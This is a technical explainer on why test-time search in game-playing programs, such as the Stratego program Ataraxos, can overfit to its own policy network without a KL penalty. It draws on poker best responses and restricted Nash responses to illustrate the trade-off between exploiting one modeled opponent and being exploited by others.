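# Search that overfits to a learned policy: why planning against one network can fail against other opponents

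## Background: learned policies, opponents and search before a move

Programs that play chess, Go or poker usually choose a move in two stages. First, a neural network trained in advance on millions of games gives each legal move a probability. Then, just before acting, the program simulates how the game might continue after different moves and uses the results to revise the network's choice. This second stage is called test-time search, and it gives game programs much of their strength.

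A simulation has to move the opponent's pieces as well as the program's own, and the most convenient stand-in for the opponent is the program's own network. This usually works, but a search that simulates only one opponent can choose moves that succeed because that opponent answers them badly. Those moves fail against anyone who answers well. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, saw this problem in Ataraxos, their program for the board wargame Stratego. Its search played far worse than its own network once they removed a penalty for straying from the network's choices.

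### Training a network by self-play

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a network computes the policy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this network, which takes a board position and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a value estimate, v. The value estimate predicts the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

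The network starts with random parameters and plays both sides of a game. The rules of the game score the final position, which gives the true result z. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing. The first part pulls the value estimates toward what actually happened. The second pulls the move probabilities toward π, the moves that a search preferred during the game. The adjusted network plays the next game, and so on, for 44 million games in the case of chess. This is self-play, and it needs no human examples. Ataraxos learned in a similar way, except that it did no searching during training: it drew moves straight from the network and shifted probability toward decisions that led to wins.

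In all those games, the network's opponent was a current or slightly older copy of itself. The value estimate therefore predicts how a game will end if both sides keep playing as the network would, which is narrower than an estimate of how good the position is.

### What the search does

The trained policy on which a search builds is its base policy, often called a "blueprint" in the game literature. The simplest way to improve on it is the rollout, a method from backgammon that Tesauro and Galperin (2025) used in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper that dates from 1996. For each legal move, the program plays the resulting position out to the end many times with different dice, using a fixed policy for both sides, and averages the points. It then plays the move with the best average. A typical decision offers about 20 moves whose values often differ by only a hundredth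 of a point, so telling them apart can take ten thousand or more simulated games per move. To save time, Tesauro and Galperin also tried truncated rollouts, which stop each game after a few steps and use the network's value estimate in place of a final result.

Backgammon players can see everything except the coming dice rolls, but in Stratego each player has 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. Those pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, and the hidden ones must be filled in before a simulation can start. A belief model does this with a network that samples likely hidden information given what the player has observed. It is trained on self-play games, where the true pieces are on record. The belief network in Ataraxos predicts the opponent's pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) used the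 same approach for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

With these parts in hand, one decision goes as follows:

1. Sample a complete position from the belief model.
2. Make each legal move, in turn, in that position.
3. Let the network choose the next moves for both sides, up to a fixed depth.
4. Read off the network's value estimate for the position reached.
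5. Repeat with fresh samples and average the estimates for each move.

The score of a move a after N samples is Q(a) = (1/N) Σ V(hᵢ, a), where hᵢ is the i-th sampled position and V(hᵢ, a) is the value estimate at the end of the rollout that starts from hᵢ with move a. The simplest search plays the move with the highest Q. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) allows any rule that turns the old policy and these averages into a new policy, and some rules change the policy much less than this one does. In its match against the most decorated human player, Ataraxos used 1,000 rollouts of 40 moves each and took about 1.26 seconds per move. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a program for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that also uses rollout search. It samples hidden states, and the trained network plays on from each candidate move.

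The procedure assumes in three places that every simulated player behaves like the base policy. The belief model samples the pieces that the base policy would probably hold after making the moves seen so far. The rollout moves are the base policy's moves. The number at the end is a prediction of the result between two copies of the base policy. As Sokota and colleagues say of Ataraxos, the averages approximate self-play values whoever the actual opponent is. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) says that in SPARTA, a search method for Hanabi, the searching player likewise assumes that the others will always play the blueprint. Hu and colleagues warn that their belief model is accurate only while the other players follow the blueprint.

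### Best response, equilibrium and two measures of strength

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent policy. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of +0.10. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.10, so the best response is to play paper every time.

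When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors that means each player chooses each move a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing alone.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) defines it as what a best-responding opponent earns against the policy, minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. The equilibrium value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so the 40/30/30 player has an exploitability of 0.10. A player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every round with scissors. Switching from the 40/30/30 policy to its best response, always playing paper, therefore gains an average of 0.10 per round against the 40/30/30 player but raises the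 worst-case average loss from 0.10 to 1 per round.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game the size of Stratego, so researchers mostly report Elo ratings, which come from results between actual players. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A (wins plus half the draws) is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because good play involves a lot of randomization, which can narrow the margins between players.

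The two measures can give very different results. In a pool of 40/30/30 players, a player who always chose paper would rank first until someone who played scissors joined.

### When the assumption does harm

Search can help even when it assumes the wrong opponent. One of the networks that Tesauro and Galperin tested played backgammon at about the level of a human beginner and lost 0.65 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong program. When it chose its moves using rollouts, in which the same network played both sides, it lost only 0.02 points per game, even though the simulated opponent was much weaker than TD-Gammon. The mismatch probably mattered little because a good backgammon position is good against almost any opponent.

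Mistakes do more damage in chess, but the usual chess searches do not take the opponent's replies as given. The classical method, minimax, assumes the best reply at every turn. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that minimax has to try all moves because a harmless-looking move may lead to a deep attack. Suppose a move wins if the opponent misses a certain capture and loses if the opponent finds it, and the base policy gives the capture a probability of 10%. Rollouts with that policy score the move at 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, while minimax scores it at −1. AlphaZero's tree search does not try every move, but it selects moves for both players and favors those with a high value or few visits so far, so it tends to find the capture given enough simulations. A plain rollout search revises only the move about to be played, so its simulated opponent still misses the capture 90% of the time, however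 many rollouts the program runs.

There is also a theoretical reason to worry less about games of perfect information, where everything is visible. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces its whole policy with one that picks the action with the best average result at every decision point, using each new policy as the base for the next. Sokota and colleagues note in their work on update equivalence that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. This is limited comfort, because a search during a real game takes only one such step. In rock-paper-scissors, where neither player sees the other's choice in time, the same process cycles from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper.

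Hidden information causes the trouble because it makes the value of a decision depend on how the players would have acted earlier and in situations that never arose. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Matching Pennies. The second player secretly picks heads or tails, and then the first player picks. The first player earns 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, each player picks heads two-thirds of the time, and the first player earns 2/3 on average.

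Suppose the first player now searches with the correct belief that the hidden choice is heads with probability 2/3. Picking heads earns an average of 2/3 × 1, and picking tails earns the same average, 1/3 × 2, so a search that takes the highest average may return "always heads". An opponent who notices will switch to tails, and the first player will earn nothing. The search could return a policy as exploitable as any in the game even though the base policy was an equilibrium, the belief was exact and the averages had no noise. Kubicek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that any fixed belief about an opponent's past decisions can lead to highly exploitable play. Gadget games, which let the simulated opponent decline to enter the position, are meant to remove that belief.

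Unfamiliar opponents add to the difficulty. Human Stratego players arrange and move their pieces differently from Ataraxos, so their games reach positions that are rare in its self-play games. To help the belief network handle such positions, the Ataraxos team trained it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

### Measuring distance from the base policy

One defense is to charge the search for every departure from the base policy, which requires a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For policies p and q over the same moves it is

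D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

with one term for each move k. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

If a base policy q plays three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a revised policy p plays them with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms of the divergence are 0.2355, −0.0810 and −0.0693, which add up to about 0.085. (The numbers are from a weather example in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).) With p and q exchanged the sum is 0.092, so the order matters. Ataraxos puts the revised policy first. In that order, a revised policy that always plays the first move has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) points out that the divergence is infinite if the revised policy gives any probability to a move that the base policy never plays, so a penalty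 of this form rules out such moves.

A KL penalty reduces a strategy's expected score by a coefficient times the strategy's KL divergence from a reference policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, always playing paper has a divergence of ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 from the 40/30/30 policy and gains 0.10 points against it. With any coefficient above about 0.083, the penalty for switching fully to paper exceeds the gain.

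### Overfitting, in learning and in search

In supervised learning, a program uses examples labeled with the right answers (the training data) to find a rule that also works on examples it has not seen (the test data). A rule overfits when it does well on the training data but badly on the test data. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an extreme example from character recognition. A rule that memorizes the correct label of every training image and answers "1" for all other images gets a perfect training score without learning to recognize characters.

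Overfitting can also come from selection alone. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen.

A search before a move tries each candidate move in rollouts against a simulated opponent and selects the one with the best results. The simulated opponent corresponds to the training data, and the opponents the program actually meets correspond to the test data. A move can be selected by luck, which more rollouts will correct. It can also be selected because the base policy, which controls the simulated opponent, responds to it badly. Real opponents may respond better, and more rollouts against the same policy will only reinforce the mistake.

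Researchers had already found the same pattern in training. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that agents trained with fixed partners overfit to them and could not cooperate with a new one. It compares using a variety of partners to adding altered copies of images to a training set. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that, in one laser-tag game, a policy lost an average of 34.2% of its reward when paired with one from a separate but identical training run. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because they required no coordination.

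It is hard to keep the test separate from the network being tested. Tesauro and Galperin graded their players on about 800 backgammon positions. The largest improvement they measured, a 6.6-fold cut in errors, came from a search that used TD-Gammon's network. They advised some suspicion of that figure because rollouts with the same network had produced the answer key.

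## The Stratego experiment: search that played worse than its own network

The strongest earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, did not search before its moves. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, explained that searching the game tree did not scale to Stratego. Sokota and colleagues got search to work in Ataraxos with a fairly simple method that uses one formula, two coefficients and a thousand simulated continuations. When they set one of the coefficients to zero, the search became much weaker than the network it started from.

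Their paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. The 2026 revision is titled *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* and adds Barrage (a short form of Stratego), Hanabi, and the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

### The program and its match against Niemeijer

Ataraxos has one network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them. The team trained the two together by self-play for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, playing 163 million games. Training the belief network took another four days on four chips. The total cost is less than $8,000 at current prices, while the team estimates that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

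In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. The arrangements favored Niemeijer. The games were spread over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and he earned $100 per win and $50 per draw on top of a $1,000 fee. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so any weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85% with draws counted as half. The Ataraxos website has an archive of all 20 games.

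An equal player would have had less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing this well if the games had been independent. They weren't, because Niemeijer could change his approach as the games went on, but that should have helped him. At the Stratego World Championship the following month, attendees won two of 40 demonstration games and lost the other 38.

People do not play like the Ataraxos network, so the search at its normal settings clearly does not fail badly against opponents who play differently from the network. But these results don't show how much the search adds, because Niemeijer and the attendees never played against the network without search.

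### How the search picks a move

On its turn, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and tries every legal move in each one. The number of arrangements is roughly 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, it samples 40 arrangements, which makes 1,000 rollouts in total but only 40 per move. Because it tests every move on the same arrangements, a lucky sample helps them all, and the comparison between moves is less noisy than if each had its own sample.

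Each rollout lasts 40 moves, including the candidate move. For each legal move a, q(a) is the average of the network's value estimates (from −1 to +1) at the end of that move's rollouts. The games against Niemeijer ran from 165 to 1,420 moves, so a rollout usually stops long before the game would end, and the value estimate has to account for the rest of the game.

Ataraxos does not simply play the move with the highest q. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

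Σ π(a) q(a) − α D(π‖ρ) − β D(π‖π_θ),

where D is the KL divergence. The first term is the average value of the moves that π would play. The last term is the penalty for leaving the network's policy, π_θ, and its coefficient β is 0.02. The middle term pulls toward ρ, the magnet policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Its coefficient α is 0.002.

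This problem has an exact solution. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives, for every move,

(α + β) ln π(a) = q(a) + α ln ρ(a) + β ln π_θ(a) + constant,

and therefore

π(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) ρ(a)^α π_θ(a)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

Ataraxos then draws its move at random from π.

The exponent 1/(α+β) multiplies q. At the normal settings it is about 45, so a lead of 0.01 in q (half a percentage point of expected score) multiplies a move's odds by about 1.6. The network's probabilities are raised to the power 10/11, which gives them nearly their full weight, and the magnet's are raised to the power 1/11.

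The coefficient β can also be read as a handicap on moves the network plays less often. If the network plays one move r times as often as another and the magnet weights the two equally, the rarer move's q must be higher by β ln r for the two to become equally likely. With r = 70, that is 0.085, or about four percentage points of expected score. With β = 0, there is no handicap.

Sokota and colleagues describe the search as one more step of the training that produced the network, since both use the same two penalties. According to the schedule in their supplement, the magnet coefficient had fallen to about 0.002 by the end of training, the same value as in the search. The coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the latest network was 0.1 in training, five times its value in the search. They say the search can take a bigger step because it changes the policy in only one position, whereas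 a change to the network's parameters affects its play everywhere, and because it has far more simulations for that one position.

### What happened without the penalty

The team rated the network alone and the search under various settings. These are all with the trained belief network:

| Player | β | α | Rollouts | Moves per rollout | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 40 | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
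| Shorter rollouts | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 10 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| Fewer rollouts | 0.02 | 0.002 | 200 | 40 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |
| Fewer, shorter rollouts | 0.02 | 0.002 | 200 | 10 | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
| No magnet | 0.02 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Stronger network penalty | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 40 | 2160 | 2124–2201 |
| Network alone | – | – | – | – | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| No network penalty | 0 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 40 | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

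The full search is 123 points above the network, for an expected score of 67%. Without the network penalty, the search is 362 points below the network, for an expected score of 11%, and 485 points below the full search, for about 6%. Sampling error cannot account for the unpenalized search's deficit against the network. Even if the search were at the top of its interval and the network at the bottom of its own, the search's expected score against the network would be only 13%. The unpenalized search also takes about 1.26 seconds per move, some 300 times as long as the network.

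The other settings matter much less. The smallest search in the table takes about a fifth of the full search's time and achieves 60% of its improvement over the network. Ratings rise with search size, but the larger searches' intervals overlap. The full search's interval also overlaps with those of the versions with no magnet or with a stronger network penalty, so the table alone doesn't show whether 0.02 and 0.002 are the best coefficients.

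The team also tried the full search with a uniform belief, which ignores evidence from the opponent's play about the hidden pieces. This version was rated 2148, 70 points below the full search but still above the network alone. Removing the trained belief model lowered the rating about a seventh as much as removing the network penalty.

These percentages are predicted from ratings, and the authors are cautious about Elo in Stratego, so a real match between the full search and the network might be closer than 67 to 33. The rating gaps are still large enough that the order of the players is hard to doubt.

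They think the collapse happens because, without the penalty, the search "overfits to idiosyncrasies of the move network" and so picks moves that other players answer better than the network does.

### A position with three moves

A small example shows how this could happen. It uses the real formula and coefficients, but the position and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there are three legal moves, which the network plays with probabilities 0.70 (A), 0.29 (B) and 0.01 (C). The rollouts give them q values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, and the magnet is uniform over the moves. C is a bluff that sends a weak piece toward a strong one as though it were the Marshal (the highest-ranking piece). In the rollouts, the network also plays the opponent's side, and it usually retreats. Other opponents capture the weak piece, so against them C is worth −0.30. The values of A and B don't depend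 on the opponent.

With the penalty, the weight of each move is π_θ(a)^(10/11) × exp(45.45 q(a)), since a uniform magnet cancels out. The weights are 68.1 for A, 12.3 for B, and 0.0152 × 234 = 3.6 for C. Dividing each weight by their total, 84, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Value against the network | Value against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 70% | 29% | 1% | +0.094 | +0.090 |
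| Search, β = 0.02 | 81.1% | 14.7% | 4.2% | +0.098 | +0.080 |
| Search, β = 0 | under 0.01% | about 0% | over 99.99% | +0.120 | −0.300 |

With β = 0, the weights are exp(500 q(a)), so the network's 1% probability for C has no effect on them. C's value is only 0.02 higher than A's, but that makes C exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as A.

The unpenalized search looks like the best of the three policies when tested against the network, but against any other opponent it turns a small advantage into a clear disadvantage.

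The penalized search also does slightly worse than the network against other opponents (0.080 versus 0.090), because it quadruples the probability of a bad move. The penalty makes the mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. The real search still gains 123 points overall, probably because most of its corrections are sound. For example, if the same position comes up without C, the network plays A about 71% of the time, for a value of 0.094. The penalized search plays A about 85% of the time and gains 0.0028, while the unpenalized search plays A almost always and gains 0.0059.

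If gains and losses simply added up over a game, the penalized search would need about four of these plain positions to offset one position with a trap like C, and the unpenalized search would need about 67. If one position in 20 had such a trap, the same rollouts and averages would make the program stronger at β = 0.02 and much weaker at β = 0.

There is also reason to expect traps among the moves that the network seldom plays. In self-play the network plays both sides, so it has had the least training in answering the moves it rarely makes. The handicap β ln r is largest for those moves. A pull toward random play has no such effect, because it does not distinguish between moves the network plays often and moves it almost never plays.

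### Was it really overfitting?

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed more than one thing. Setting β to zero removes the network's probabilities from the formula, but it also shrinks α + β from 0.022 to 0.002, which raises the multiplier on q from 45 to 500. A lead of 0.01 in q then multiplies a move's odds by 148 instead of 1.6. No row in the table has one of these changes without the other, because every search that keeps a network penalty has a multiplier of 50 or less.

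Noise may explain some of the collapse. With 40 rollouts per move, if the value estimates at the ends of those rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.2, each move's average will typically be off by about 0.03. At a multiplier of 45, an error of that size changes a move's odds by a factor of about four, and the network's probabilities still limit the damage. At 500, the factor is more than three million, and the search in effect plays whichever move got the luckiest rollouts, an example of the winner's curse. Noise may also matter at the normal settings. In the table, going from 200 rollouts to 1,000 added 29 points with the longer rollouts and 20 with the shorter ones, although those differences are within the margins of error.

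Another possible cause is the loss of randomness. Stratego players have to bluff unpredictably, and at β = 0 the program nearly always makes the same move in the same position. The team saw a related problem during training. When they reduced the pull toward randomness too quickly, the networks often became easy to exploit. But an opponent has to know a player's patterns to exploit them. Against a fixed policy, unpredictability has no benefit in itself. The expected score is an average over the moves one might play, so some predictable way of playing always does at least as well as any random mixture. If the rated games were against fixed programs, lost randomness is probably a minor cause, unless those programs happened to play well against the search's particular patterns.

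The paper describes the ratings in its training curve as coming from games against "a fixed reference opponent", but it does not name the opponents used to rate the different searches. They could be close relatives of the move network, such as earlier versions from the same training run, or programs that play quite differently. The explanation is less convincing if they were earlier versions. Those would probably share many of the network's bad replies, so a search that exploited those replies should have done reasonably well against them.

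Two further experiments would do a lot to separate the possibilities.

One test is to run the search with β = 0 and α = 0.022, which keeps the multiplier at 45 and removes only the pull toward the network. In the three-move example, this search plays C about 64% of the time and is worth −0.16 against other opponents, so it should still do badly if the paper's explanation is right. If its rating recovered to about 2200, the high multiplier would have been the problem. A low rating would be harder to interpret, because the search might lose just by playing too many mediocre moves. The stronger magnet spreads probability over every legal move, and a move that is worse than the best one by 0.05 is still a tenth as likely.

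In the other, more telling experiment, the original β = 0 search plays against the move network itself, the one opponent that the rollouts simulate correctly. If the beliefs and averages were exact, a search that took the highest q on every turn would score at least 50%, which is what the network scores against itself. Each of the search's moves would be at least as good as the network's average choice, assuming the network took over afterward, and on the next turn the search would improve on the network again.

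If the search overfits to the network's replies, it should beat the network and lose to other opponents. If it also loses to the network, its averages must be wrong even for the opponent they assume. The cause could be noise, or the search could be steering games into positions where the network's value estimates are unreliable. In either case, the network's odd replies would not be the main problem.

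The 11% figure is the Elo formula's prediction from the two ratings, and it cannot replace the result of this match. Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot show that a player beats the network but loses to everyone else.

Neither experiment appears in either version of the paper or in the supplement. At 1.26 seconds per move, a thousand games as long as those against Niemeijer would take the search only about 100 hours on one H100. Until someone runs the experiments, the safe conclusion from the table is that this search needs its network penalty. It is still unknown how much of the 485-point difference comes from the network's bad replies and how much from a multiplier of 500 applied to noisy averages.

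### The penalized search against other opponents

With the penalty, the improvement carries over to opponents that the search never simulates. The best evidence comes from the games in the 2026 revision, where the team tested the program with and without search.

Barrage is played with eight pieces a side instead of 40. The search uses 1,024 rollouts of ten moves each, and its settings amount to β = 0.1 and α = 0.001, which makes the multiplier on q only about 10. The program again played Niemeijer. Without search, it won 26 games, lost 21 and drew three, a score of 55%. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew five, a score of 67%.

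This is encouraging, but 50 games is a small sample. If the games were independent, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about nine points, so luck could have produced it. Niemeijer may also have played differently in the two sets of games. Still, this comparison has an advantage over the classic Stratego match because the same human expert faced the program with and without its search.

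The dou dizhu results are much more precise. In this game one player, the landlord, plays against two others, the peasants, who cooperate. Each player sees only their own cards. For each decision the search samples the unseen hands, uses about 200 rollouts and plays every one of them to the end of the game, so it does not depend on value estimates. It has no magnet, and its network penalty is equivalent to β = 0.2 in the units of that game's score. The team compared Ataraxos with its own policy network and with two earlier dou dizhu programs, PerfectDou and DouZero. The numbers are average scores, with both roles counted equally:

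| Opponent | Network alone | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy network | 0 | 0.107 ± 0.012 | 0.107 |
| PerfectDou | 0.152 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.015 | 0.047 |
| DouZero | 0.286 ± 0.004 | 0.350 ± 0.016 | 0.064 |

(The zero is there because any policy breaks even against itself. The ± figures are standard errors.)

The search helps against both outside programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, by three to four standard errors, but it helps about twice as much against the network it simulates. The gain against the network exceeds the gain against PerfectDou by 0.060, or roughly three standard errors, and the gain against DouZero by 0.043, or roughly two.

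We would expect this pattern if some of the search's improvements work against any opponent and others depend on how the network replies. This comparison is also the closest the paper comes to the missing Stratego match, because it includes the opponent that the search simulates. It is imperfect because PerfectDou and DouZero are weaker than the network, and search might improve results against weaker opponents by a different amount even if it didn't overfit.

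Against DouZero, almost all the gain came when Ataraxos played the two peasants (0.126, compared with 0.003 as landlord), but results split by role are noisier, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.04. Sokota and colleagues take the larger gains on the peasant side as a sign that search improves coordination between partners.

The team also varied the strength of the dou dizhu penalty, playing 2,500 deals against PerfectDou at each setting. They report no matching games against the policy network, which would help show whether the search was overfitting. If it was, weakening the penalty would keep increasing the gain against the network while shrinking the gain against PerfectDou.

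## The cost of a best response to one fixed opponent

Noise may explain part of the collapse in Stratego, but a search can fail even when its averages are exact. The policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent is often extreme, and other opponents can beat it easily.

### A small gain and a large loss

In Kubicek and colleagues' Matching Pennies game, the first player earns 1 for a match on heads and 2 for a match on tails. The first player's equilibrium policy earns 2/3 on average whatever the second player does.

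Suppose the first player's model of the opponent is slightly off equilibrium and picks heads 70% of the time. Against this model, heads earns 0.70 on average and tails earns 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, so the best response is to pick heads every time.

| First player's policy | Opponent picks heads 70% | Opponent picks heads 60% | Opponent always picks tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (heads 2/3 of the time) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
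| Best response to the 70% model | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0 |

The best response gains 0.033 if the model is right but can lose 0.667, 20 times as much, if the model is wrong. It can also lose to an opponent who isn't hostile. Against someone who picks heads 60% of the time, it loses 0.067, twice the possible gain.

The trade-off gets worse as the model gets closer to equilibrium. If the model picks heads 67% of the time, the best response is still to pick heads every time and the possible loss is still 0.667, but the gain is only 0.0033, so the possible loss is 200 times the gain. A strong base policy therefore does not protect against this kind of failure.

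Against a fixed policy, no random mixture of moves beats the best single move, so a best response puts all its probability on one move, however small its lead, unless moves tie exactly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) compares best responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. The response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips per hand, about half the maximum possible in that game. Near equilibrium, many moves are almost equally good, and a best response chooses between them based on tiny differences.

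Kubicek and colleagues saw the same drift in a learning algorithm. They took policies for Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors with exploitability below 0.02 and trained them further on a single decision, holding the belief about the other player's choice fixed. When the magnet followed the changing policy, the policy gradually became an exploitable best response.

### Best responses in poker

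Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the effect with seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for an exact best response, so they grouped similar hands to get a simplified game with 6.45 billion states. For each program they typically watched 5 million hands, counted how often it folded, called or raised in each situation, and computed the best response to those frequencies.

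They then played each best response in the full game against its target, against the other six programs, and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium player. Scores are in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

Each best response beat its target but lost on average to the other seven players. The results against A60, a very weak program, show how specific the winning strategies were. The best response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from it, and CFR5, which does not try to exploit its opponents, won 93. Yet all six best responses to other programs lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 millibets per hand.

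Some closely related programs shared weaknesses. S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium-finding method applied to the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the method ran. The best response to S1399 still won 75 against S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. But it lost 46 to S2298, another program from the same method. An overfitted search in Ataraxos might keep some of its advantage against earlier versions of the same network, depending on how similar those versions were to the current one.

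### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues propose a compromise for a player who has a model of the opponent but doesn't fully trust it. In each hand of a modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The other player doesn't know which case applies. A restricted Nash response is that player's strategy in an equilibrium of the modified game. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

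The result is the best available bargain in a precise sense. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, no other policy with exploitability of ε or less scores higher against the model. The proof is short. When the opponent is free, it plays as damagingly as it can, so the response earns the equilibrium value v minus ε. Its total is

p × (score against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

Any other policy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε in the second part. It can't also score higher against the model, because its total would then exceed that of the restricted Nash response, which is already a best response to this opponent.

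In Matching Pennies with the 70% model, the restricted Nash response stays at equilibrium until p reaches 20/21, or about 95%, and then switches to picking heads every time. Always picking heads risks losing 20 times what it could gain, so it is worthwhile only if the model is more than 20 times as likely to be right as wrong.

Poker has better options in between, probably because a policy covers many decisions and some changes gain a lot while adding little exploitability. Li and Huang used a close variant of the method against an opponent that called far too often. Setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent that deviated only mildly, however, almost no gain was available at low risk.

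Flipping a coin between equilibrium play and a full best response works much less well than the restricted response, because the player still uses the full best response half the time. In Li and Huang's main comparison, with p = 0.5 and the same opponent models for both methods, the mixture had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, while the restricted response had about 0.15.

For the poker tournament, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each target so that the response's exploitability was near 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. The averages against others below are calculated from their match results:

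| Target | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: others | CFR5: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

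The restricted responses gave up most of the profit against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but made money on average against the other opponents. Targeting a particular opponent helps mainly in games against that opponent. Over all eight opponents, including CFR5, the restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78 millibets per hand, while CFR5 averaged 56.

Johanson and colleagues also tested an adaptive player against two outside programs they had not modeled, Bluffbot and Monash, which they compared to held-out data in supervised learning. The player chose among four counter-strategies. It beat the programs by more than CFR5 did when these were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. The best responses had done well on average against the four modeled opponents, but all of that advantage came from exploiting A80.

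### When the model comes from limited data

The guarantee for restricted Nash responses assumes that the model is accurate whenever the opponent follows it. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested what happens when the model is built from a limited number of observed games. The opponent was an overly aggressive poker program based on one called Orange.

As p increased, the responses scored better against the model, but beyond a point they did markedly worse against the actual program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, a higher p made the responses both easier to exploit and less profitable.

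The source of the data also mattered. A million games of the target playing against itself showed exactly how it usually played, but they were useless for this purpose because they contained no examples of its replies in situations it avoided. For those situations, the model used a default in which the target always called, and the best response then steered play toward them. Observing the target against a player that called and raised at random worked much better because it forced the target into more kinds of situations.

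Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets the confidence p separately for each information set, meaning a situation as the deciding player sees it. One version uses

p = P_max × min(n/10, 1),

where n is the number of times they had observed the opponent in that situation and P_max is the highest confidence allowed. With no observations, p is zero and the opponent is free to make its most damaging reply. With five, p is half of P_max.

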